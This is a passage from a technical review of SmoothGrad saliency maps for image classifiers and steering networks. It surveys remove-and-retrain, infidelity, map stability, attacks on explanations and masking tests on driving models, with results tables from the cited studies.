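2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues used shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map found the useful pixels.

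They trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results. They made each SmoothGrad map from 15 noisy copies of the image. They also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, an edge detector that uses no trained network. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from each photograph in Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (food).

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
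|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Raw gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing the nine tenths of each image that SmoothGrad ranked most important lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Hooker and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad is less accurate than a random guess and often worse than a single gradient, even though averaging many gradients takes far more computation.

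A partial explanation is that the ranking uses signed gradients, so strongly negative values come last, below zero. Removing the top 90% of pixels therefore leaves those with the most negative gradients, which may influence the class score as strongly as those with the most positive ones.

A companion experiment, in which Hooker and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pixels, fits this explanation. On Birdsnap, the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking gave 64.64% accuracy, and the bottom tenth, left after removing the top 90%, gave 65.02%. A random tenth gave only 37% to 38%. The useful pixels thus seem to be at both ends of the ranking, as expected if the strongest influences have opposite signs. For SmoothGrad-Squared, which has no negative values, the top tenth gave 55.32% and the bottom tenth only 12.40%.

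SmoothGrad would look better than SmoothGrad-Squared if judged by the companion experiment alone. Sarpong and Commey call these two measures comprehensiveness, the damage from removing the top features, and sufficiency, the damage from keeping only those features. They count both among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent.

Ranking pixels by signed value would make even less sense for a steering network, because it would delete the pixels that push the car to the right first and those that push it to the left last. A remove-and-retrain test of steering maps should rank pixels by the absolute value of the finished average.

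### Why squaring and variance did better

Squaring explains only part of the improvement. When Hooker and colleagues squared single gradient maps without averaging, the maps did slightly better than random ranking, but not nearly as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad score alike because they produce almost the same map when the average gradient is small compared with its fluctuations, as it often is. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They did not explain why this happens or why it helps.

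Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the deleted area strongly affects the score. They compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses information about the network. One removes random individual pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
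|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing bird's head. A map with large solid highlights therefore has an advantage over a speckled one, even if neither shows what the original network used.

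Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. These covered nine kinds of map, including SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Blurring also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce other distortions. Differences in the maps' blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the data and the share of pixels removed.

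The high scores of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. The two methods may find the regions the network uses, but their maps also have the shape that scores well on the test.

### Whether retraining tests the model or the data

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the network that the map describes. They argue that if accuracy drops, the original network still very likely used the deleted pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the score as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

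Song and colleagues prove that the score can improve while a map loses all its information about the network. In their example, each image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. Depending on the network, the map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher. If a program changes every map so that it ranks the first pixel higher, the maps no longer contain any information about the network. But the test then deletes the only useful pixel in every image, so the score is as good as it can be.

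Duplicate information causes the opposite error, in which a faithful map gets a bad score. Suppose a steering network uses only the left lane marking and the map highlights it. If that marking is deleted from the images, a new network could learn to steer by the right one, and its error would hardly rise. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing increasing shares of the pixels to detect this, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

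Their result therefore shows that photographs remain easy to classify without the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest by signed value, but the original network may still have used those pixels.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues measure how well a map predicts the effect of changing the image, without retraining the network. They define the infidelity of a map Φ as

INFD = E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

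Here, I is a random change to the image, with one value for each pixel, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop in the network's output when this change is subtracted from the image. IᵀΦ is the drop predicted from the map, calculated by multiplying each pixel's change by its score and adding up the results. The infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. For a steering angle, it is measured in square degrees, so an infidelity of 4 would mean that the predictions are typically about 2 degrees off.

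The score depends on which changes the researchers choose. The table gives the squared errors for a small and a large increase in brightness from x = 0 in the earlier one-pixel example, f(x) = 0.5x + 0.05·sin(40x). SmoothGrad uses σ = 0.1, and the blank map predicts no effect.

| Increase in brightness | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000003 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
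| 0.157 (one ripple) | 0.099 | under 0.000001 | 0.006 |

The ranking of the two methods again depends on the size of the change. For the large change, even the blank map has lower infidelity than the raw gradient, because predicting no effect is more accurate than predicting an effect five times too large. A method can therefore lower its infidelity just by scaling down a map with exaggerated values, without changing the order of the pixels.

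Yeh and colleagues found that averaging lowered the infidelity of the raw gradient on all three image sets. For some comparisons, they multiplied the map by the difference between the image and a reference image so that the scores estimated contributions instead of sensitivity.

| Images | Kind of map | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Sensitivity | 4.12 | 1.84 |
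| MNIST | Contribution | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Contribution | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet | Contribution | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the networks and the changes differ. The improvement within a row ranges from 55% for sensitivity maps of digits to 4% for ImageNet, whose photographs are the closest of these to road scenes. The changes replaced the image with a noisy reference image for the sensitivity maps and removed random squares for the others. Both changes are large, and large changes tend to favour an averaged slope.

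Yeh and colleagues also proved when averaging is sure to help. The infidelity of the averaged map is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the maps for the individual noisy copies. C₁ is small if the network responds to a change in nearly the same way on the noisy copies as on the original image, compared with the size of the maps' errors. C₂ lies between 0 and 1, and is small if the errors of the individual maps cancel out.

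With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so averaging cuts the infidelity by at least 37.5%. With C₁ = 0.09 and the same C₂, the factor is 1.25, so the formula does not guarantee an improvement. If C₁ is 0.25 or more, the bound is useless however well the errors cancel. Adding more noise may make the errors cancel better, but it also changes the network's behaviour on the copies, which raises C₁. This agrees with the advice to keep the noise low enough that the steering angle hardly drifts.

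### Why infidelity and remove-and-retrain disagree

A map with zero infidelity can still fail remove-and-retrain. For the earlier network that steers by two lane markings, y = 0.5L − 0.5R, the SmoothGrad map is +0.5 for the left marking and −0.5 for the right. This map predicts the effect of every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. A signed ranking puts the left marking first, so remove-and-retrain would delete it from every image and keep the right one. If a new network could steer by the right marking alone, the test result would suggest that the marking ranked highest by the map was unimportant.

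Infidelity is computed with the original network, so it isn't affected by information that a different network could have used. It also uses the sign and size of every value in the map, while remove-and-retrain uses only the order of the pixels, so making a map fainter can improve its infidelity score but doesn't change its remove-and-retrain result.

However, infidelity brings back the problem that retraining was meant to solve. An image with a square missing is unlike the training images, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary ones. For a steering network, it may therefore be better to use changes that occur on real roads, such as darkening an area the shape of a shadow.

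### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a network or dataset for which they know in advance where a map should be blank. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and modified two classifiers so that each class score could depend on only one of the four. Any highlight in the other three is therefore wrong. They scored each map by the share of its positive values that fell in the correct photograph, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network uses it.

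They tested 11 methods, including the raw gradient but not SmoothGrad, whose score follows from its definition. If a photograph cannot affect a class score, its gradient is zero in every noisy copy, so the average is also zero. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient are therefore certain to pass, and the test can't show which is better within the correct photograph. The test would be more informative for VisualBackProp, which leaves out the fully connected layers and could highlight part of the road scene that those layers don't use.

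Rao and colleagues also report that smoothing improved some methods considerably. They smoothed by blurring finished maps across neighbouring pixels, which SmoothGrad doesn't do, so their result is not evidence for SmoothGrad.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) examined the assumption behind all gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Each image in the study had two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern of lines. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the raw gradient highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

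Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the map for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They also proved that, for a simplified version of the task, a network with one very wide hidden layer can have equally large gradients everywhere the signal might appear, regardless of where it is in the current image.

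These maps may still show sensitivity correctly. The network has to detect a digit in either place, so its output could well respond to changes in both. But a person would probably read the map as showing what determined the prediction, and half of it is wrong for that purpose. Road images have the same property, since lane markings appear in different places on left and right bends. On a left bend, a gradient map might highlight an empty strip of verge because a marking often appears there on right bends.

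These results are for raw gradients. SmoothGrad may not remove the leakage, because adding random noise to individual pixels doesn't move the digit from one block to the other, so averaging wouldn't necessarily cancel the gradient in the empty block.

For real photographs, Shah and colleagues used a variant of remove-and-retrain called DiffROAR. They kept either the top k% or the bottom k% of the pixels, trained a new network on each version and took the difference:

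DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive difference means that the higher-ranked pixels are more useful. The pixels were ranked by absolute value, so the sign problem in the test by Hooker and colleagues doesn't arise. For standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. The difference was positive for a simpler, fully connected network on photographs of house numbers.

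Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to cause errors, made the difference positive on all four datasets tested. With k at 20%, for example, the difference was between about −5 and 2 percentage points for three other standard networks and roughly 15 points after adversarial training. Adversarial training also removed the highlights from the uninformative block in the digit experiment. But it produces a different network, so the cleaner maps would not describe a steering network already in use.

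One doubt about gradient maps applies to classifiers but not to steering networks. It concerns the relation between a classifier's scores and its predictions, a matter bearing on the debate to which *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) belongs. For scores S, the softmax probability of category c is

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. But it adds ∇g(x) to the gradient of every score. Two classifiers that always make identical predictions can therefore have very different gradient maps. DAVE-2 has no softmax, so two such steering networks that give the same angle for every possible image also have the same gradients.

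### A comparison from 2026

More recent results are more favorable to SmoothGrad than those from remove-and-retrain. *Playing the network backward* (2026) introduces a different explanation method and includes the raw gradient and SmoothGrad in its comparison. The SmoothGrad maps use 50 copies and a noise level of 10% or 15%. The table shows five of the eight scores.

| Score | Better if | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, 10% | SmoothGrad, 15% |
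|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Higher | 0.556 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Pixel flipping, first version | Lower | 6.33 | 6.06 | 6.05 |
| Pixel flipping, second version | Lower | 5.91 | 5.19 | 5.17 |
| Selectivity | Lower | 5.027 | 4.489 | 4.429 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Lower | 1.448 | 0.726 | 0.735 |

SmoothGrad was better than both the raw gradient and integrated gradients on all eight scores, and its intervals never overlap with those of the raw gradient. The two noise levels gave almost the same results, so the exact level within this range seems to matter little for these classifier scores.

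The scores do not all measure faithfulness. The pointing game checks whether the strongest highlight falls on the object, which is close to measuring plausibility. Maximum sensitivity measures robustness to slight changes in the image, which is separate from faithfulness. Pixel flipping and selectivity come closest to measuring faithfulness because they track the network's output as the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed. SmoothGrad's gains on these two were 4% to 12%, much smaller than its gains on the pointing game and maximum sensitivity. Such tests usually don't retrain the network, so one can object that the altered images are out of distribution.

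A different definition of faithfulness can reverse the ranking. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure faithfulness with an "explanation gap", which treats any departure from the raw gradient's graininess as a loss, so SmoothGrad cannot beat the raw gradient on this measure.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) had already compared the consistency of such scores across images and methods and found them unreliable. It advises developers to use several metrics and investigate why they differ, because a single metric could be misleading.

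### Whether better scores help people

A map can also be judged by how well it helps people understand a network. Kares, Speith and colleagues compared mathematical metrics with a study of 166 people in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025). The participants, graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Their tasks included estimating an image classifier's accuracy.

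The choice of method did not affect how much participants trusted the classifier or how satisfied they were with the explanations. Grad-CAM improved their performance most, but guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical metrics. Some of these metrics were related to how well participants understood the classifier, though often in a counterintuitive way. Guided backpropagation's maps also barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Good metric scores therefore do not guarantee that a method will pass that test or help users.

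Yeh and colleagues had included SmoothGrad, which that study left out, in a smaller study. They trained two networks to tell birds from frogs in images that contained both a photograph and a caption, and they knew that one network relied on the photograph and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and tried to work out which part each network used.

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
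|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and SmoothGrad's lower infidelity did not help them do better than that. With 32 answers per method, the differences between the first three rows amount to one or two answers. The optimised map had an advantage because the researchers computed it by removing the left or right half of the image, and participants had to make the same left-right distinction. An engineer who suspects that a steering network relies on the verge instead of the lane markings could similarly remove each in turn and record how much the steering angle changes.

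## Stability of the maps

Another way to check a SmoothGrad map is to change something, compute the map again and compare the two maps. The meaning of the result depends on what was changed.

| Change | What stays the same | Should a faithful map stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| New random noise at the same σ | The image and the network | Yes, apart from sampling error |
| A tiny change to the image | The network and, very nearly, the steering angle | Only if the network's sensitivity stays the same |
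| A rewritten network that computes the same function | Every output | Yes |
| Retraining from new random weights | The architecture, the data and roughly the accuracy | Only if the new network uses the same cues |

Drawing more noisy copies of the image shrinks the differences between maps that come from new noise, but it can't remove those from a changed image or a changed network.

### Tiny changes to the image

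Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared maps of 512 ImageNet photographs before and after slightly altering the photographs. In the simplest test, they raised or lowered each pixel value at random by 8 grey levels out of 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the raw gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference image.

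Cameras add random noise, especially in poor light, and this noise alone could make the maps of successive video frames differ. The overlap score overstates the change, because a dot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

Deliberate changes to the image altered the maps more. The attack takes up to 300 small steps, each chosen to increase the difference between the original image's map and the altered image's map, and keeps every pixel value within 8 grey levels of the original. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlight moved from the truck to a cloud above it, although the network still recognised the truck.

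They explain this with the second derivatives of the output. If δ is the change to the image and H the matrix of second derivatives, the gradient changes by about Hδ. For a simple network g(w·x), every pixel's gradient changes by the same proportion:

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker can make w·δ large by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. If the squared weights add up to 1, Σᵢ|wᵢ| can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs. That is 388 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and 199 for DAVE-2, so such attacks should be less effective on a steering network's smaller input. The small CIFAR-10 photographs were indeed harder to attack than those from ImageNet.

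In this simple network, the same change would also alter the output, so on a steering network it would turn the wheel. Deeper networks allow the two to come apart. Even there, keeping the label the same is a weak condition, because a class score can change considerably before the label does. Dombrowski and colleagues set a condition that also makes sense for a steering angle, by holding the outputs themselves nearly constant. They chose a target map h_t and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

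‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, g the network's output and γ the importance of keeping the output the same. On the classifier VGG-16, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map closely resembled that of a cat. Across 100 photographs for each of six methods, no classification changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

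Their explanation is geometric. All the images that produce the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient. The creases in ReLU networks create such bends. For networks with softplus instead of ReLU, they proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

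βC · d

where d is the distance along the surface, C depends on the weights and β is the sharpness of the softplus, so rounder creases give a lower limit.

Averaging over noisy copies has a similar effect. At σ = 0.05, it reduced the swing of the slope in the earlier one-pixel example to about a seventh of its original size. This is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' bound on how much the map can change.

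When Dombrowski and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the manipulated images, using 10 noisy copies of each, raising the noise level brought the maps closer to the originals. They then attacked SmoothGrad directly. The resulting maps resembled the target less than those from attacks on the raw gradient, even though the changes to the images were generally at least as large. SmoothGrad therefore makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it.

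### A guarantee against small changes

An attack that fails doesn't rule out a better one. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, looked for a certificate, which is a proven minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after any change up to a given size. They started with a version of SmoothGrad that takes the absolute gradients in each copy, divides them by the largest one and then averages. If pixels i and j have average scores aᵢ and aⱼ, and

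Φ(Φ⁻¹(aᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ aⱼ

then no change of length ρ or less can push pixel i below pixel j. The length is the straight-line distance between the two images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This formula assumes unlimited copies. With n copies and d input values, the certificate has to allow for a sampling error of

c = √(ln(2d/(1 − p)) / 2n)

where p is the probability that the guarantee holds. For an ImageNet photograph, with p at 95% and the usual 50 copies, c is 0.395. The formula subtracts it twice, so two pixels must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the certificate covers them. DAVE-2's smaller input would hardly help, as c would still be 0.38. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced c to 0.031, but the guarantee was still practically empty. The likely reason is that a few extreme gradients set the scale and squeeze most of the scores close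 to zero.

Sparsified SmoothGrad therefore changes the map. In each noisy copy of the input, it gives a value a 1 if its absolute gradient is among the largest (the top 10%, for example) and a 0 otherwise, then averages over the copies. In that example, a score of 0.8 means the value was in the top 10% in 80% of the copies. With σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, the formulas guarantee that this value will stay ranked above every value that scored 0.52 or less. The certificates for the top 20% of values in ImageNet photographs at ρ = 0.03 were no longer empty.

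But 0.03 is a very short distance. It allows a change of 7 grey levels in one colour value of one pixel, or of one grey level in each of 58 of the photograph's 150,528 values. The random noise in the first test by Ghorbani and colleagues has a length of about 12, about 400 times as long.

Sparsified SmoothGrad would also lose much of what makes a steering map useful. It drops the signs, so pixels that push the steering left look the same as pixels that push it right. It marks a tenth of the values in every noisy copy, even if the network barely responds to the image. The guarantee applies only to this modified map, not to an ordinary signed SmoothGrad map.

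Changing how the network is trained can also make its maps more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) recommends this over designing new explanation methods, because stability depends on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights. The improvement depends on the kind of training. When Levine and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist attacks on its labels, the maps from before and after an attack overlapped by 58.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training. Training against attacks on the maps themselves raised the overlap above 80%.

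### Rewriting the network without changing its function

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two digit classifiers that always agree. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1. The other takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every value, and has different constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. If m is the shift, w the weights of a unit in that layer and b its original constant, then

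w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The remaining layers are identical, so both networks have the same outputs and gradients. Any difference between their maps must come from how the pixels are encoded.

SmoothGrad can average maps other than the raw gradient, and Kindermans and colleagues found that it inherits the result of the method it averages. The table includes layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

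| Method averaged by SmoothGrad | Same shift for every pixel | A pattern added to every image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zero | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
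| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different map | Different map |

The methods that fail do so because the shift changes their reference image. In the two-marking network with both markings at 0.8, the shift changes the gradient-times-input scores from +0.4 and −0.4 to −0.1 and +0.1, because zero now means white instead of black. This is dangerous because nobody chose the new reference. Kindermans and colleagues used this effect to design a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit.

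Anyone combining SmoothGrad with gradient times input should therefore state which brightness counts as zero. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method can be trusted, since guided backpropagation passes it but failed the weight-randomization test by Adebayo and colleagues.

### Retraining the network

Two networks trained on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, can drive equally well and still have different maps. On a road of constant width, the left and right markings give the same information about the car's position. One network may learn to follow the left marking and the other the right, and faithful maps of the two would then differ.

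The maps can differ even if the two networks give the same angle on every road image. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the sky, a and b, are always equally bright. Adding 5(a − b) to the steering output then leaves the angle unchanged on every road image, but adds +5 to one pixel's gradient and −5 to the other's. Training on road images doesn't penalise such a term, so one can remain from the random starting weights. SmoothGrad preserves it in full, because its noise changes a and b independently and the term is linear. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows more generally that a function's values on the surface formed by the data don't determine its derivatives perpendicular to that surface.

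Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers that assign the same labels can have almost arbitrary gradients, except near the boundary between classes. Their proof changes the scores without changing the labels. It would not work for a steering network, because any change in the network's output changes the steering angle.

They also trained 200 networks on each of two image sets and compared raw-gradient maps of the same image from networks with different starting weights. As a baseline, they compared maps of different images from a single network. The table gives SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps, and the ordinary correlation.

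| Images | Measure | Same image, two networks | Two images, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | SSIM | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Bowel tissue | SSIM | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Bowel tissue | Correlation | 0.92 | 0.00 |

For clothing images, two networks' maps of the same garment had a lower SSIM than one network's maps of different garments. For tissue images, the maps depended much more on the image than on the starting weights. Because the results differed so much between the two image sets, neither is much of a guide to road images.

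Results for SmoothGrad also vary between studies. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.82. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM was the least consistent, at 0.29. But *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) found that every method, including SmoothGrad, gave considerably different maps for two separately trained copies of a chest X-ray classifier. SmoothGrad's maps were among the least similar between two different architectures, and Grad-CAM's were the most similar.

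The amount of training data may also affect stability. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, found that the features gradients ranked highest overlapped between training runs about as much as random selections would. A simple statistical test chose the same features every time. The study is an extreme case because it had only 13 samples.

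An engineer can measure how much the maps of an input vary by computing many of them and recording the mean and standard deviation at every pixel, as Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) did in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*. In one version, they used several separately trained networks, and in the others, they used a single network and randomly switched off or varied parts of it. They tested the method on photographs, faces and house-price prediction, a regression task, but not with SmoothGrad.

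They also divided the standard deviation by the mean to get a single score. This works badly for signed steering maps, because a pixel that pushes the steering right in one network and left in another has a mean near zero, so the ratio is huge. Showing the mean and standard deviation side by side is clearer.

Part of the variation in SmoothGrad maps between retrained networks is sampling error. If each network gets fresh noise, the expected variance of a pixel's score is the variance due to retraining plus s²/n, where n is the number of noisy copies of the image and s is the standard deviation of the pixel's gradient across those copies. With s = 3 and n = 50, sampling error contributes 0.18. If the observed variance is 0.50, retraining accounts for about 0.32, or a standard deviation of 0.57 degrees per unit of brightness.

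Comparing saliency maps by region can be more reliable than comparing them by pixel. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, scores each region using different models' Grad-CAM maps, and correlates the scores between models. These correlations stayed stable across training runs, even though individual maps can vary. On a road image, the regions could be the left marking, the right marking, the verge and the sky.

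Black and colleagues found that averaging the maps of several networks also makes them more repeatable. For steering networks, the averaged map is exactly the map of the networks' average angle. This map is useful if the car steers by that average, but if the car uses only one of the networks, averaging may hide that network's peculiarities.

### Stability and faithfulness

A blank map is perfectly stable under all four changes but explains nothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that if a method aims only to reduce sensitivity to the input, the best solution is a constant. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found that guided backpropagation maps varied less than integrated gradients maps and took this as a sign of confidence, but the guided backpropagation maps may instead be stable because they depend so little on the weights.

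Conversely, a faithful map can be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity before and after their attack. The fragility they found is in the network, so a method that hid it would be less faithful.

Heavier smoothing makes SmoothGrad maps more alike across inputs. Suppose a ReLU in a steering network passes on a cue that matters only on left bends, and its input is +1 on a left bend and −1 on a straight road. The table shows how strongly the cue appears in the SmoothGrad map, which depends on the share of noisy copies that switch the ReLU on.

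| Standard deviation of the noise at the unit | Left bend | Straight road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% |

In the last row, the map barely changes as the car enters the bend, so it no longer shows when the network uses the cue. A viewer might mistake this lack of change for a sign that the map is reliable.

Some smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing on handwritten digits, the maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the image, while their infidelity (their error in predicting the network's output) first fell and then rose. The noise level that gave the most stable maps was therefore higher than the one that gave the most faithful maps.

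## Tests on driving networks

Several research groups have changed road images and recorded how a driving network responded. Such experiments test faithfulness more directly than inspecting the maps, but few of them used gradient maps. A brief search found no direct test of SmoothGrad's faithfulness on a steering network, but the experiments with other maps help in designing one.

### Shifting the highlighted regions

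Bojarski and colleagues tested PilotNet's VisualBackProp masks by moving parts of the image sideways. They selected every pixel where the mask exceeded a threshold, then widened the selection by 30 pixels because each value in a deep feature map depends on a large area of the image. They shifted the selected pixels, the remaining pixels or the whole image, and recorded the median change in PilotNet's output over 200 images.

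Shifting the selected pixels sideways changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the remaining pixels had a much smaller effect, so the selected regions contained most of what PilotNet steered by. A sideways shift is a sensible test because it imitates a car that is off-centre in its lane, which PilotNet had learned to correct.

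The result is weaker evidence about the exact pixels in the masks. Widening the selection by 30 pixels turns a single highlighted pixel into a patch up to 61 pixels across. At the network's resolution, that patch would be nearly as tall as the image, which has 66 rows. Such a selection could cover most of the road even if the mask were inaccurate. The experiment included no comparison with a region of the same size chosen without the mask, such as the road directly ahead.

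### Masking one region at a time

Kim and Canny, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested a map that was part of the steering network itself. The network has five convolutional layers, like NVIDIA's, followed by an attention layer and a component that stores information from earlier frames. The attention layer makes the map by giving a weight to each position in a 10 × 20 grid.

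They sampled 500 points from the attention map, with more points where the weights were high, and grouped nearby points into clusters. They then set the pixels inside each cluster's outline to zero and measured how much worse the network predicted the steering. If masking a cluster made no difference, they removed it from the map. This removed 62% of the clusters on driving footage from the company Comma.ai and 58% on footage from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley.

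More than half of the highlighted places failed the test, although the network steered as accurately as one without attention. On the Comma.ai test footage, its average error was 2.44 degrees at the best setting, against 2.54 degrees for a network like NVIDIA's. Kim and Canny explain that an attention layer has to let through anything that might matter. For example, it may highlight bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers then determine that there is no sign.

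Masking regions one at a time can also eliminate a region that matters. If either lane marking alone is enough to keep the car on course, masking only the left or only the right one has no effect. The procedure would discard both, even though the car would leave the road if both were masked. Masking pairs of regions would reveal this.

Another weakness is that the procedure measures prediction error, but a test of a saliency map should measure the change in the network's output. If a mask moves the steering from 1 degree left of the human driver's angle to 1 degree right of it, the output changes by 2 degrees but the error stays the same.

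### Comparisons between maps

*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compared three pixel-level maps with an object-level one, which gives a single score to each car, lane or traffic light. The three driving networks in the study output yes-or-no predictions of whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, rather than a steering angle.

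The researchers masked up to 60% of each image, starting with the areas the map marked as most important, and measured how closely the answers matched those for the intact image. A lower score means the answers changed more, so the map was more faithful. Five licensed drivers also rated how convincing the maps were on a scale from 1 to 5, with at least three drivers rating each example. Each cell in the table lists the results for the three networks in the same order.

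| Map | Fidelity score (lower is better) | Drivers' rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level masking | 30.9, 40.0, 33.4 | 4.20, 3.52, 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.0, 42.2, 39.0 | 3.31, 2.74, 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1, 47.3, 38.6 | 3.25, 2.91, 3.20 |
| Raw gradient | 44.3, 46.4, 39.4 | 3.43, 2.99, 3.24 |

The raw gradient had the worst fidelity score on two of the three networks, but the drivers found it slightly more convincing than the other pixel-level maps on all three. This is another case where plausibility did not match faithfulness.

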